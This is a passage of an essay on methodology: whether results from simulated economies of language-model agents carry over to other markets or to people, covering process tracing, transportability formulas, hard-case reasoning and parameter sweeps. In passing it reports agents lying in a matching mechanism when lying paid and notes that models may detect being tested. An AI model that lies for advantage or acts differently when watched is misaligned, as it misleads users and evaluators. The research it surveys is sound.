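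In this method, researchers first work out the chain of events that leads from cause to effect in the experimental system. They then compare that system with the target system at a late stage that any influence on the outcome must pass through. If changing the cause still affects that stage in the target, earlier differences have not blocked its influence, so the researchers don't need to examine every link.

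Steel's main example is aflatoxin B1, a product of mould that causes liver cancer in several animal species. Its effect varies greatly between species because they metabolise it differently. People who had consumed it also had more liver cancer, but many carried hepatitis B, which causes the same disease. Researchers could compare late stages of its metabolism in animals and in human cells without first tracing the whole process in people.

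For mediation in a market, a suitable late stage to measure would be the share of trades in which both sides deliver. The number of trades would be a poor measure, because Ng and Shen's agents traded less under mediation but still ended up better off. A researcher might check deliveries in a short trial before running a costly study of welfare.

If researchers must learn that every link works in the target, they will already know that the intervention works there, and the original experiment is unnecessary. Philosophers call this the extrapolator's circle. Khosrowi argues in *Extrapolation of causal effects* (2019) that Steel's method has difficulty avoiding the circle when the intervention is new to the target. In the aflatoxin case, people had already consumed the toxin and developed cancer, so researchers only had to explain an observed outcome, whereas policymakers usually want to predict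 one that hasn't happened yet.

Khosrowi's example is a programme that gives out free bed nets against malaria. The nets work only if people hang them properly, and in some places people have used them for fishing. Where nobody has received a net, existing data can't show how people would use one. Khosrowi suggests testing the insecticide on local mosquitoes and asking residents what they would do with a net. Their answers may be unreliable, but relying on them is better than assuming that the new place is like the one where the programme has already run.

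The circle matters little when the target is another simulation, because a researcher can run the intervention there, but it does matter for a market that companies have yet to launch. Unlike toxicologists, designers of such a market can make the target resemble the experiment. They could copy the tested mediator and trading rules exactly, although they would have much less control over the agents that users bring.

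### Adjusting for a known difference

Sometimes researchers know that the target differs from the simulation in a particular feature, and know how that feature changes the effect. They can then calculate what to expect. The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed a general theory of when such a calculation is possible, which they call transportability. In the simplest case, the formula is

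P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z)

The asterisk marks the target. The expression do(x) means that the researcher imposes rule x instead of merely observing it, y is the outcome, and z is the feature that differs. Writing the formula once with the intervention and once without, and subtracting, gives

effect in target = Σ_z (effect in source where the feature is z) × (share of target where the feature is z)

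In a hypothetical example, punishment raises a group's earnings by 30 points if its members can communicate and lowers them by 10 if they can't. If 80% of groups can communicate, the predicted average effect is 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × (−10) = +22 points. If 20% can, it is 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × (−10) = −2 points. The average effect is zero when 25% of groups can communicate.

Now suppose that every group in the original simulation could communicate. The researchers would know the +30 but not the −10. For a target where 20% of groups communicate, their prediction would be 6 + 0.8 × (the unknown effect):

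| Assumed effect without communication | Predicted average effect in the target |
|---|---|
| +30 | +30 |
| 0 | +6 |
| −10 | −2 |
| −40 | −26 |

More runs would measure the +30 effect more precisely but wouldn't reduce the uncertainty about the unknown effect. Exact data on how many target groups communicate wouldn't reduce it either. Alsobay and colleagues could estimate both effects in their human experiment because they varied communication. All conditions in Ng and Shen's market allowed messages, so the results give no basis for predicting how mediation would work among agents that can't communicate.

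The formula also assumes that the intervention does not change the feature. If the threat of punishment led more groups to talk, weights based on their earlier habits would be wrong. The formula further assumes that communication has the same influence in both places. Khosrowi gives an example from schools where this kind of assumption fails. Extra tuition may strengthen the benefit of schooling in one population but weaken it in another where classmates look down on pupils who need help. Adjusting for the number of pupils with tuition would then make the prediction worse. To rule this out, researchers need evidence from the target about how the feature works, which can lead back to the extrapolator's circle.

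### Realistic and calibrated simulations

Researchers can also make the simulation more like the target. If the two have the same payoffs, network and length of play, none of these can explain why an intervention works in the simulation but fails in the target. If the simulated agents also reproduce human data, researchers have some reason to trust the simulation under conditions they have not tested on people.

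Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, checked this reasoning against a large human experiment. Participants played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours in a network. With each neighbour, a player earned 7 points if both cooperated, 10 if only the neighbour cooperated, and nothing otherwise. One network was a lattice of 625 players with about four neighbours each. The other was an irregular network of 604 players with between 2 and 16 neighbours each.

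The researchers put language models in the same positions. They labelled the actions "green" and "brown" so that the models would be less likely to recognise the game. Of nine models, a version of Llama 4 came closest to the average human cooperation on the lattice, so the researchers used it for the main analysis. Part of its agreement with the human data therefore comes from choosing the best of nine. But the model then also reproduced the human result that cooperation was about as common on the irregular network as on the lattice.

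The table also includes versions in which players' neighbours changed every round. The number after each average is the standard deviation between individuals, in percentage points.

| Network | Neighbours | People's cooperation | Models' cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice | Fixed | 36.8% (17.0) | 29.1% (6.9) |
| Lattice | Changing | 29.2% (20.9) | 23.8% (4.7) |
| Irregular | Fixed | 40.5% (15.8) | 31.4% (14.8) |
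| Irregular | Changing | 32.2% (20.9) | 36.1% (8.9) |

In three of the four conditions, the models differed much less from one another than people did. In two conditions, players who all cooperated at random with the average human probability matched the spread of human behaviour better than the models did. The models also responded to their neighbours differently from people. After a model cooperated on the fixed lattice, its chance of cooperating again typically differed by about 40 percentage points from that of people in the same position. Replacing a fifth of the models with random players brought some results closer to the human data but did not correct these responses.

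Individual differences can decide whether an intervention works. Two populations might each cooperate half the time. In the first, half the agents always cooperate and the others never do. In the second, every agent has a 50% chance of cooperating in each round. A new rule then suspends anyone who defects three times in a row. In the first population, the rule removes all the defectors, and cooperation rises to 100%. In the second, it removes an eighth of the agents in the first three rounds, and the rest still cooperate half the time. Researchers could not tell these populations apart using a simulation that matched only the average cooperation rate.

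The table contains a real example of a similar problem. Among people, keeping the same neighbours was associated with about 8 points more cooperation on both networks. Among the models, it was associated with 5 points more on the lattice but 5 points less on the irregular network. The model results come from single runs, so the exact differences may change, but a simulation with fairly accurate averages can evidently still get the direction of an effect wrong. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues conclude that matching averages may be enough to forecast outcomes under similar conditions, but not to design interventions.

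### Credible worlds and analogies

Many influential models in economics are not meant to be realistic in this way. Thomas Schelling placed two kinds of counters on a checkerboard and moved any counter with too few neighbours of its own kind. Even a mild preference for similar neighbours produced strong segregation. Many social scientists think they learned something about real cities from this unrealistic model.

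The economist Robert Sugden explains such generalisations by treating models as credible worlds, meaning descriptions of worlds that could have existed. People often generalise from some real cities to others that differ in many ways, and on Sugden's account they can do the same from an imagined city. The better its assumptions fit with each other and with what is known about people, the more confident they can be. *Credible worlds, capacities and mechanisms* compares this account with Cartwright's.

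Credibility is a weak test of simulations that use language models, because the models produce plausible behaviour even when it differs from what people do. The agents in Ng and Shen's market negotiate, complain and sign contracts much as traders might. This makes the market believable, but it is not evidence that mediation would raise welfare among real traders.

The philosopher Francesco Guala also treats generalisation from experiments as reasoning by analogy, and defends this account against criticism in *The Role of Experiments in Economics* (2014). But he holds that researchers need evidence from the target to establish that the laboratory resembles it. A standard example is the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder in an auction tends to be the one who has most overestimated the prize. Bidders in laboratory auctions lose money this way, and data on oil companies' returns from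 drilling rights help to show whether bidders outside the laboratory do too. Guala's *Extrapolation, Analogy, and Comparative Process Tracing* finds that analogy and process tracing are similar in spirit, although process tracing is more detailed.

Researchers sometimes put the burden of proof on critics by asking them to name a difference that would spoil the analogy. Critics should try, because a specific objection can lead to a better experiment. But Mayo (2008), in *Methodological Issues in Experimental Economics*, calls it an argument from ignorance to treat critics' failure to name a difference as evidence that the analogy holds. A critic could easily miss the important difference. In the experiments on prompts, few people would have guessed that rewriting a persona as a list would lower GPT-5.2's cooperation by 75 points.

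The philosopher Julian Reiss argues that talk of internal and external validity encourages poor reasoning, because it suggests that researchers must establish a claim in a model system before they can establish it for the target system. A company planning a market for shopping agents could instead start by asking how often the agents in that market fail to deliver, whether they would use a mediator and what delays would cost. A simulation might help answer one of these questions, alongside sales records and small trials.

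### Do language-model agents have anything at stake?

A more basic objection is that language models may not face social dilemmas at all. Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026), in *Same Method, Different Task*, argue that cooperation is a problem only for agents with interests of their own. Models learn to predict text, and they gain or lose nothing in the interactions they describe, even when they write convincingly about a selfish fisher. Downes and colleagues accept that groups of models can reproduce the spread of conventions or opinions, where nobody needs a motive to act against the group, but doubt that the same models can show how cooperation, punishment or bargaining works.

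Researchers cite several findings that fit this view. Llama 3 8B already tended to cooperate against its stated interest before the training that turns a text predictor into a helpful assistant, and that training weakened the tendency. This counts against the common explanation that models cooperate because companies train them to be agreeable, but the finding comes from one model and one game. The narrow range of behaviour in the network experiment also fits this view.

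Downes and colleagues also ran a pilot with 540 agents from three model families. Groups of four drew materials from a shared stock for eight periods. Some agents only read about the payoffs. Others had a reserve of 50 units, paid 20 units per period and dropped out for good if the reserve reached zero. To survive, they had to draw at least 13.75 units per period on average. Afterwards, the surviving agents stated how much they would take for each amount that others might take.

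When others took little, Llama's agents with a reserve planned to take 12 units less than those without one, and Nova's planned to take 9 less. Claude's agents planned to take almost the same amount with or without a reserve. Between 22% and 32% of agents with a reserve dropped out. No agent planned to take the maximum regardless of what others did, whereas about 30% of people free-ride in a comparable test based on a different game.

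The pilot can't show that models fail to respond to a social dilemma, because it did not contain one. The program granted every request in full, even when the stock was too low, and the stock always recovered from zero to 30 units. No agent could therefore harm another or free-ride on another's restraint. Downes and colleagues acknowledge this, and describe the pilot as a test of whether lasting consequences change behaviour. They find it suggestive that some agents went bankrupt while holding back, even though this helped nobody. But the agents had read that they shared a limited stock, so their restraint may have been a reasonable response to a misleading description.

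The matching experiment shows that models can pursue an advantage. They lied often under the Boston rule, where lying helped them, and rarely under deferred acceptance, where it didn't. Downes and colleagues could accept this, because they expect better reasoning to make models follow whatever payoffs the prompt states. In their view, a model that acts on stated payoffs still has no payoffs of its own. The disagreement then matters in practice only if agents with their own payoffs behave differently from agents that follow stated ones.

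They propose a test that could show this by comparing ordinary language models, models that face lasting consequences during a game, and models trained on the results of their own interactions. They predict that only the third group will contain free riders, conditional cooperators and punishers in proportions like those among people. Another possible explanation is that models behave alike because they all play the same average character. If so, giving them varied personas should be enough to make them differ. Na and colleagues' results offer some support for this explanation, since a single trait taken from human data made simulated groups much more realistic. However, the researchers had to supply the variety themselves.

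Anthis and colleagues (2025) defend the use of language models to simulate people. They regard the known problems, including too little diversity and poor generalisation, as tractable, and suggest richer prompts and training on social science data. They think researchers can already use such simulations for pilot and exploratory studies. The objection about stakes does not rule out these uses, because a simulation can help a team choose which of twenty interventions to try on people even if the agents want nothing, as long as it ranks the interventions better than guesswork would. The objection is more serious when a simulation replaces the human experiment.

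Simulated agents' lack of stakes is a less serious problem when the claim is about AI agents. If deployed shopping agents run on the same kind of model, they lack stakes to the same degree, so this gives no reason to expect them to behave differently. That would change if companies trained deployed agents on the profits from their own trades. Results from models trained mainly on text might then carry over poorly, even with the same market and instructions.

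### Studying agents' properties instead of more games

Some researchers in cooperative AI think that adding more games is the wrong response to these problems. They argue that familiar games are too simple and have probably appeared in models' training data. Models' behaviour also changes with wording, and models may detect that they are being tested. They can also cooperate only because they are bad at pursuing a goal. These researchers propose studying properties that affect cooperation, such as keeping commitments when doing so is disadvantageous, judging whom to trust, or punishing those who break a norm.

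To predict outcomes from a model's properties, researchers would need one set of experiments to measure how a property affects outcomes when agents interact, and another to measure how strongly a particular model has it. They could test for the property with many different tasks, including some that don't look like tests. They would still run whole simulations, but mainly to check their predictions.

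In the fishery, for example, a separate test of whether a model reduces its catch after someone else overfishes might have predicted that DeepSeek-V3 would cope with a weak partner and GPT-4-turbo would not.

The approach has the same weakness as the transport formula, because it assumes that a property has a similar influence in the new setting. Guilt, for example, improved results greatly in Cleanup but only slightly in Harvest. Properties may also be hard to measure, since an instruction to be cooperative made Gemini more cooperative at one payoff scale and less at another. After measuring a property in one game, researchers would therefore need to test it in others before using it to predict an intervention's effect.

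## When is a single environment enough?

One environment may be enough to show that an intervention can work, or that it doesn't always work. The psychologist Douglas Mook defended experiments of this kind in a 1983 article, *In Defense of External Invalidity*. Critics often dismissed laboratory studies because the setting was artificial or the participants were unusual. Mook replied that many experimenters never meant to predict what happens outside the laboratory. They may want to know whether something can happen at all, or whether a theory correctly predicts what happens in the laboratory.

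### Showing that something is possible

In Ng and Shen's market, agents instructed to care only about their own utility handed more than half of their trades to a mediator. This proves that such agents can adopt a mediator without being forced to, at least when their instructions recommend it. It doesn't show that agents usually will, or that most markets would benefit.

An existence proof is more informative when more people doubted the possibility. Inbar (2020), in *Unjustified Generalization*, notes that even a perfectly reliable laboratory effect disproves only the claim that the effect never occurs. Often nobody believed that claim. Inbar also quotes the psychologist William McGuire's warning that a stubborn and resourceful researcher can find some situation that confirms almost any relationship.

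Simulations make this search easier, because the researcher sets every payoff and can quickly try many versions of the economy. Suppose an intervention helps in none of them, and each test has a 5% chance of showing a benefit by accident. A team that tries 20 versions has a 64% chance of at least one apparent success. Rerunning the successful version would probably expose the accident, but it wouldn't show whether a real effect was limited to that version.

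Philosophers disagree about whether we can learn anything about the real world from an existence proof in a very simple model. Till Grüne-Yanoff argues that we can, even if the model is "minimal", with no known similarity to any real system. On his account, we learn from a model if it gives us good reason to change our confidence in a claim about what is necessary or impossible. Someone who thinks that segregation always requires strong prejudice should be less sure after seeing Schelling's checkerboard model, where mild preferences produce it. But they can't learn from the checkerboard alone what caused segregation in a particular city.

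Fumagalli (2016), in *Why We Cannot Learn from Minimal Models*, objects that defenders of the view that we can learn from minimal models never explain which features of them we are supposed to learn from. He also questions whether minimal models exist. Almost any model resembles its target in some respect, so a strict definition that rules out any resemblance may cover no models. A looser definition that includes models whose resemblance nobody has checked would make the view trivial.

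Whether results from a single simulated economy count against a claim depends largely on whom the claim is about. Groups of DeepSeek-V3 agents sustained a shared fishery without fines for all twelve months. This counts against the claim that no group of language models can do so, and Fumagalli's objection doesn't arise because the agents are themselves language models. The same runs count against a similar claim about human fishers only if there is some reason to think that people could behave as these agents did.

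### Refuting a general claim

One environment can also refute a claim about all environments. Levy explains in *Case Studies* that a researcher can show a condition isn't necessary by finding a case where the outcome occurs without it, or that it isn't sufficient by finding a case where it is present and the outcome doesn't follow. The fishery that survived without fines is a case of the first kind. The universalisation instruction is not sufficient to save the fishery, because Llama 2 agents destroyed it even with the instruction.

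Levy adds that a single case can do this only if measurement error is low. In a simulation, a programming mistake or a misread reply could produce a false counterexample, so even a claim about all environments should be tested with more than one run.

It takes more than one exception to refute a claim about what usually happens, but a few can be enough. If an intervention works in at least 90% of environments, it has at most a 10% chance of failing in one environment picked at random, and at most a 1% chance of failing in both of two environments picked independently at random. This calculation doesn't apply if the researchers picked the two environments because they expected the intervention to fail there.

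A counterexample can refute a general claim, but it doesn't establish its opposite. In Han, Duong and Perc's model, some fines raise cooperation but lower welfare, which refutes the claim that more cooperation always means more welfare. The model doesn't show that fines are generally harmful, because moderate fines raise welfare in it.

A failure in a new environment does not show that the original result was wrong. List (2026) makes this point about replications with human participants in *Don't Give Up on Lab Experiments*. If a second team changes the participants or the setting and finds a smaller effect, the first estimate may still be right for the original setting. So contracts could have raised payoffs in *CoopEval*'s games and still been of little use in Ng and Shen's market.

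### Testing a sharp prediction

If a theory makes a definite prediction about an environment, a test in that environment alone can show that the theory is wrong there, even if the environment is artificial. Standard theory predicts that the scale of the payoffs doesn't matter. But in the experiment by Han, Huynh and colleagues, changing the scale greatly changed Grok 4.20's cooperation, so the theory is wrong about that model in that game. This doesn't show that Grok ignores incentives, because a model can respond to both the scale of its payoffs and the differences between them.

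*CoopEval*'s theorem is much less testable, because it doesn't determine which equilibrium the players will reach. Any cooperation rate between 0% and 100% would have been consistent with it. The theorem didn't need experimental confirmation, and the experiment's high scores under contracts don't provide any, but they are informative about the six language models.

### Easy tests and hard tests

A single case is more informative if researchers choose it for its difficulty, an idea that the political scientist Harry Eckstein developed in 1975. *Five Misunderstandings About Case-Study Research* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes a clinic that wanted to know whether organic solvents cause brain damage in workers. The clinic chose one workplace that followed every safety regulation, rather than sampling many. Damage there would make damage likely at less careful workplaces too. This is a "least-likely"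 case, one where the hypothesis seems least likely to hold. Levy calls the reasoning the "Sinatra inference", after the song about New York in which anyone who can make it there can make it anywhere.

A "most-likely" case, by contrast, tests a thesis where it is most likely to hold. In the 1960s, sociologists tested the thesis that well-paid workers were losing their working-class identity by studying Luton, a prosperous English town with high wages and stable jobs. They found a distinct working-class culture even there, which made the thesis doubtful everywhere.

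McKeown (2016), in *Article Review 56*, analyses such cases with Bayes's rule, which gives the probability of a theory after a new result:

P(theory | result) = P(theory) × P(result | theory) / P(result)

Suppose researchers think an intervention is equally likely to be broad (it works in most social dilemmas) or narrow (it works mainly where conditions favour it). The probabilities of success in this table are invented.

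| Setting | Success if broad | Success if narrow | Probability it is broad, after a success | Probability it is broad, after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 98% | 80% | 55% | 9% |
| Unfavourable | 60% | 10% | 86% | 31% |

A success in the favourable setting barely changes the researchers' original 50% estimate, because they would expect both narrow and broad interventions to succeed there. A failure there is strong evidence that the intervention is narrow, since narrow interventions have a 20% chance of failing and broad ones only 2%. In the unfavourable setting, a success is more informative than a failure.

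Most of the environments in this field leave an intervention much room to help and little to do harm, so success in them is weak evidence that it would work in a wide range of environments. Reputation's failure in the traveler's dilemma deserves more attention. Partners changed every round, which is when a reputation system should be most useful, and agents without one had plenty of room to improve, but neither version of the system raised their score.

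That failure counts heavily against these two systems unless the game contained an obstacle that nobody noticed. This happened in Flyvbjerg's own research. He chose the Danish city of Aalborg to study whether rational planning could withstand political power, because planning was stronger there than anywhere else in Denmark. If it failed in Aalborg, it would presumably fail everywhere. Halfway through, he found that the local chamber of industry was also much more powerful than its counterparts elsewhere. Planning had faced an unusually strong opponent, so its weakness in Aalborg implied little about other cities.

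How hard a test is also depends on the claim being tested. In Ng and Shen's final phase, 47% of traders always defected, which made trade difficult but favoured mediation. Neither side can cheat in a mediated trade, so a mediator has more to offer as defectors multiply. A harder test of mediation would use a market where cheating is rare and delegation is slow or costly.

McKeown doubts that researchers can agree on such labels. Bayes's rule is simple to apply, but the probabilities that go into it are judgements. If a narrow intervention had a 40% chance of success in the favourable setting instead of 80%, a success there would raise the probability that the intervention is broad to 71%, not 55%. Such disagreements fade as evidence accumulates, but they remain when there are only a few cases. McKeown was reviewing an article by Aaron Rapport, who sets out steps for judging how hard a case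 is but concludes that critics can usually find reasonable grounds to dispute the label.

Simulation designers are better placed than historians here, because they can calculate from the payoffs how hard cooperation should be and build further cases if they disagree. But the Sinatra inference also assumes that settings can be ranked on one scale from easy to hard, and Cleanup and Harvest can't be. Guilt did well in Cleanup and envy did well in Harvest, so neither game is the harder test for both interventions.

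### Why exploration starts with one environment

A broad comparison may be premature before anyone has a precise claim to test. Eckstein recommended "plausibility probes", in which researchers try an idea on one case before committing more resources to testing it. Levy agrees that these probes are useful, but complains that scholars often use the label for any case study whose purpose they haven't thought through.

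Studying one environment closely can also uncover causes that average scores don't show. In the group bookings of *Worse Together*, a benchmark would have shown only that a lead agent doesn't help. Paliskara and colleagues looked at how the runs failed, noticed that agents were ordering before they had read relevant messages, and improved the results by making them read first. McKeown thinks case studies are best at tracing how an outcome came about in this way. Flyvbjerg adds that researchers who study a case in depth typically report having to give up their initial ideas.

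The observations that suggested an explanation can't also serve as a test of it. Paliskara and colleagues also changed the suspected cause and saw the outcome change. That is good evidence about group bookings, but it doesn't show whether unread messages spoil cooperation in other environments.

Some AI safety researchers use a similar argument to call for large multi-agent experiments now. They expect companies to deploy many interacting agents, and they doubt that anyone can predict how large groups will behave from mathematical analysis alone. Simulations are cheaper than experiments on people, and researchers can run them with the same models that companies deploy. The first experiments will be too simple to predict much, but they can show which details matter and help researchers build better tools. The advocates' biggest practical worry is that the results won't generalise, because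 a team can try only a tiny share of the possible starting conditions and real deployments will grow more complicated while the experiments improve.

Their argument supports starting with one environment, but not staying with it. If a team keeps adjusting its theory to fit a simulation and its simulation to test the theory, the two can end up matching only each other. List sees narrow and broad studies as complements for this reason. A well-controlled study that doesn't generalise gives a reliable answer, but only to a narrow question. A realistic but poorly controlled study addresses a broad question without answering it reliably.

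### How the limits get lost

Mook's defence works only if readers remember how modest the conclusion was, and titles and abstracts don't always reflect that modesty. Ng and Shen list their single run per condition as a limitation, but their title refers to "Self-Interested Agent Societies" in general. The abstract of *LLM Economist* makes a stronger claim about Saez taxes than the paper's own list of contributions. Koster and colleagues' title, *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, is more careful because "can" limits the claim to a possibility.

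Inbar describes a case where researchers made broader claims to policymakers than their experiments supported. Stereotype threat is the idea that people do worse on a test when they worry about confirming a negative stereotype about their group. Hundreds of laboratory experiments appeared to support it, and in 2015 leading researchers in the field told the US Supreme Court that test scores and grades often underestimate the ability of students from certain minorities. Inbar objects that the experiments could not establish this, because they showed an effect only for selected test items under controlled conditions. The effect also seems to shrink as studies become more like real high-stakes tests. The theory predicted that asking test-takers about their background after the test instead of before it would narrow the gap in scores, but in one field experiment it did not.

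Inbar believes the long run of laboratory successes made researchers too certain to accept such failures. In his example, experts claimed more than their experiments could support, which is slightly different from a summary omitting limits that the papers had stated. His example is also a single case that a critic picked to make a point, and the titles and abstracts above are only a handful, so they don't show how common the problem is.

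Even an accurate summary can mislead policymakers. List imagines a laboratory game in which people give away much more money when giving becomes cheaper. A government might take this as a forecast of how donors would respond to a tax break, although the game measured something else. The government could not detect this mistake from the usual margins of error. List cites an analysis of 86 studies of research methods, which found that standard errors roughly double when they include variation from differences in participants, experimental design and statistical analysis.

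## What does a parameter sweep establish?

Researchers can start testing how far a result depends on their design choices with a parameter sweep, in which they rerun their simulation with different values for settings such as group size, payoffs or length of play. Each combination of values is a different environment, so a sweep is usually the easiest way to test an intervention in many environments. The findings depend on which combinations the researchers try and which settings they leave fixed.

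### One factor at a time

Statisticians use the word "factors" for the settings that a sweep varies. In the simplest sweep, researchers choose a baseline, change one factor, then return to the baseline before changing the next.

In an invented example, a mediator raises traders' payoffs by 10 points in a market where goods keep well and the mediator works quickly. The researchers want to know whether the gain depends on either condition. The table shows the mediator's effect in each version of the market.

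| | Quick mediator | Slow mediator |
|---|---|---|
| **Goods keep** | +10 | +10 |
| **Goods spoil fast** | +10 | −20 |

The mediator does harm only when it is slow and goods spoil fast, because the goods rot while traders wait. Researchers who start with a quick mediator and goods that keep, then change one factor at a time, see +10 in all three markets they test. They wrongly conclude that neither factor matters, because they never test a slow mediator with goods that spoil fast.

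The method works if the factors don't interact, meaning that changing one has the same influence whatever the values of the others. When they do interact, the measured influence of each factor depends on the baseline. Starting from the bottom right, the researchers would find that changing either factor raises the effect by 30 points. If they added the two changes, they would predict −20 + 30 + 30 = +40 for the top left, where the true effect is +10.

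A sweep that varies one factor at a time covers a smaller share of the possible combinations as the number of factors grows. Saltelli and Annoni proved this geometrically in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (2010), which describes such sweeps as the most popular practice in the literature. Suppose each factor runs from −1 to 1, with the baseline at 0. All possible combinations then form a square for two factors, a cube for three and a hypercube for more. Every setting in the sweep differs from the baseline in only one factor, so it lies within a distance of 1 from the centre, inside the largest ball that fits in the cube.

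| Factors | Share of the cube inside the ball |
|---|---|
| 2 | 79% |
| 3 | 52% |
| 5 | 16% |
| 10 | 0.25% |

Saltelli (2016) concludes that with ten factors, a typical sweep that changes one factor at a time leaves 99.75% of the possible combinations unexplored. The remaining 0.25% is a ball within the space of combinations, and the sweep covers even less than that because its settings lie on ten lines through the ball. The percentage doesn't measure how wrong the conclusions will be. If the factors don't interact, the sweep gives the right answer outside the ball too. But researchers can't find out whether they interact without changing several at once.

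### Covering more combinations

A full factorial sweep tests every combination of the chosen values. In the example, there are only four combinations, and testing them reveals the reversal. With two values per factor, eight factors produce 256 combinations and twenty produce more than a million, so researchers with many factors have to test a sample of the combinations.

Latin hypercube sampling spreads a fixed number of settings evenly over each factor's range. For 100 settings, researchers divide each range into 100 equal slices and choose the settings so that each slice contains exactly one. Every factor then takes 100 different values, however many factors there are. This guarantees good coverage of each factor separately, but not of their combinations. In an unlucky arrangement, two factors rise together across all 100 settings, so researchers can't separate their effects.

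A Sobol sequence is a fixed list of points in which later points fill the gaps left by earlier ones. With two factors, the first four points fall in four different quarters of the square, so they would cover all four markets in the example. Researchers can also add settings by continuing the list, whereas adding settings to a Latin hypercube would usually break the rule of one per slice.

Morris screening also changes one factor at a time, but without a fixed baseline. Researchers start from a random setting, change one factor, and keep that change when they move on to the next. After changing every factor once, they start again from another random setting. For each factor, they calculate the average absolute change in the simulation's output and the standard deviation of the signed changes. A large average means the factor matters, and a large standard deviation means its influence depends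 on the other factors or on its own starting value.

In the example, slowing the mediator reduces its effect by 30 points if goods spoil and doesn't change it if they keep. The average size of these two changes is 15 points and their standard deviation is also 15, which clearly indicates that the mediator's speed and spoilage interact. A single random path has a 75% chance of passing through the harmful market, and the chance that at least one of four paths does is 99.6%.

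### Dividing the variation among the factors

Variance-based indices measure how much of the variation in a result comes from each factor. Let Y be the intervention's effect and X_i the value of factor i. The first-order index is

S_i = Var(E[Y | X_i]) / Var(Y)

To find the numerator, researchers hold X_i at one value, average Y over all the other factors, repeat this for each value of X_i, and take the variance of those averages. The total index also counts every interaction that involves X_i:

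T_i = 1 − Var(E[Y | all factors except X_i]) / Var(Y)

The fraction subtracted here is the share of variation that the other factors explain without any knowledge of X_i.

If the four markets are equally common, the mediator's average effect is 2.5 points and the variance is 168.75. The average is +10 with a quick mediator and −5 with a slow one, and the variance of these two averages is 56.25. The mediator's speed therefore has a first-order index of 56.25/168.75 = 1/3. Spoilage has the same index because the table is symmetrical. Each factor's total index is 1 minus the other's first-order index, or 2/3. The two first-order indices add up to 2/3, and the interaction accounts for the remaining third of the variance.

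A factor with a low first-order index can still matter. If the effects in the table were +10, −10, −10 and +10, both first-order indices would be zero because each factor's two averages would be equal, but both total indices would be 1.

Var(Y) is the between-environment variance τ² for the environments in the sweep, so the indices divide this variance among its causes. Estimating them accurately requires enough runs per setting. Suppose each measured effect in the example includes random noise with a standard deviation of 10 points. With one measurement per market, the first-order index falls from 33% to 21% and the total index rises from 67% to 79%, so the factors appear to interact more strongly than they do. With ten measurements per market, the indices are 31% and 69%.

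The methods differ greatly in cost. This table assumes ten factors.

| Method | Settings | What researchers learn |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time, one change each | 11 | Each factor's influence near the baseline |
| Morris screening, ten paths | 110 | Which factors matter, with signs of interaction |
| Full factorial, two values each | 1,024 | All interactions between those values |
| First-order and total indices, usual method with a base sample of 1,000 | 12,000 | Each factor's share of the variation |

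Rule-based simulations often take little enough compute for the last method. With language-model agents, researchers may first have to use Morris screening to drop the factors that have little effect.

### A norm that lasted a hundred generations

A famous model of cooperation shows how much a sweep can change a conclusion. In *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986), Axelrod asked how a group could sustain a norm of cooperation when punishing offenders leaves the punisher worse off. He simulated 20 agents, each of which gets one chance per round to defect. Defecting earns the agent 3 points and takes 1 from each of the others. Each of the others has the same chance of seeing the defection. The program draws this chance at random between 0 and 1, and the agent knows it before deciding. A witness can give up 2 points to take 9 from the defector.

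Each agent has two traits, boldness and vengefulness. It defects if its boldness exceeds the chance of being seen, and it punishes a defection it has seen with a probability equal to its vengefulness. After every four rounds, the program creates a new generation. Agents that did much better than average leave two copies, those that did much worse leave none, and the rest leave one. Small random mutations alter the traits.

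Axelrod ran this version five times for 100 generations. The runs ended in three different ways, but he concluded that the norm would usually collapse, because agents do better by leaving punishment to others. He then added metanorms, under which agents also punish anyone they catch ignoring a defection. This lowers the payoffs of the punisher and the punished by the same amounts as punishing a defection does. With metanorms, the norm became established in all five runs. Axelrod concluded that metanorms can prevent defection if the initial conditions are favourable enough.

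Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, rebuilt both versions of Axelrod's model and ran each 1,000 times for up to a million generations. They confirmed that the norm almost always collapses without metanorms. With metanorms, the norm was established in almost every run after 100 generations, as Axelrod had found, but it usually collapsed later. Another thousand runs of 100 generations would have made Axelrod's conclusion look more certain without revealing the later collapse.

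The payoffs help to explain the slow collapse. Suppose every agent always punishes. In each round, an agent with boldness b then gains, relative to any one of the others,

4b − 169b²/2

The agent defects with probability b, and each defection puts it 4 points ahead of the other agent, because it gains 3 and the other loses 1. The probability that it defects and a particular agent sees it is b²/2. The 19 possible punishers can take 171 points from it in total, but the other agent pays 2 points to punish, so punishment can put it 169 points behind. Its expected relative gain is therefore 4b − 169b²/2, which is greatest at b = 4/169, or about 2%.

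When boldness is this low, almost nobody sees the few defections that occur. A witness who ignores one will probably go unnoticed too, so punishing it would lower the witness's payoff more than ignoring it. Vengefulness declines, bold agents begin to prosper, and the norm breaks down. Vengefulness can also drift down by chance while nobody defects, because it then has no effect on payoffs.

Galan and Izquierdo then varied other parts of the model, with 1,000 runs of up to 200,000 generations each.

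| Change to the metanorms model | Result |
|---|---|
| Mutation a tenth as frequent | Norm collapses much sooner and stays collapsed more reliably |
| Punishing non-punishers costs a tenth as much and hurts a tenth as much | Norm collapses quickly and stays collapsed |
| Defecting earns 10 points instead of 3 | Norm survives in almost all runs |
| Agents reproduce by winning random pairwise contests | Norm collapses quickly |

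The second change is arguably more realistic than the original. An agent in Axelrod's model could gain at most 3 points per round by defecting but lose up to 3,078 for failing to punish. In real life, people who criticize a colleague for being late seldom criticize other colleagues as much for saying nothing about it.

The third change, a greater temptation to defect, surprisingly protects the norm. The most profitable boldness rises from 4/169 to 11/169, so defections become more common and easier to see, and agents that fail to punish them are caught more often. A researcher who varied only the temptation would have concluded that the norm is safer than Axelrod thought, and one who varied only the metanorm payoffs would have concluded that it is less safe.

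Galan and Izquierdo answer the objection that no society keeps the same rules for a million generations. They argue that nothing in the model fixes how long a generation lasts in real time, and that a claim about sustaining a norm is a claim about the long run. The objection also has less force against the variants in which the norm collapsed quickly. Galan and Izquierdo do not blame Axelrod for missing these results, because the necessary computing power didn't exist in 1986.

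### What a second program adds

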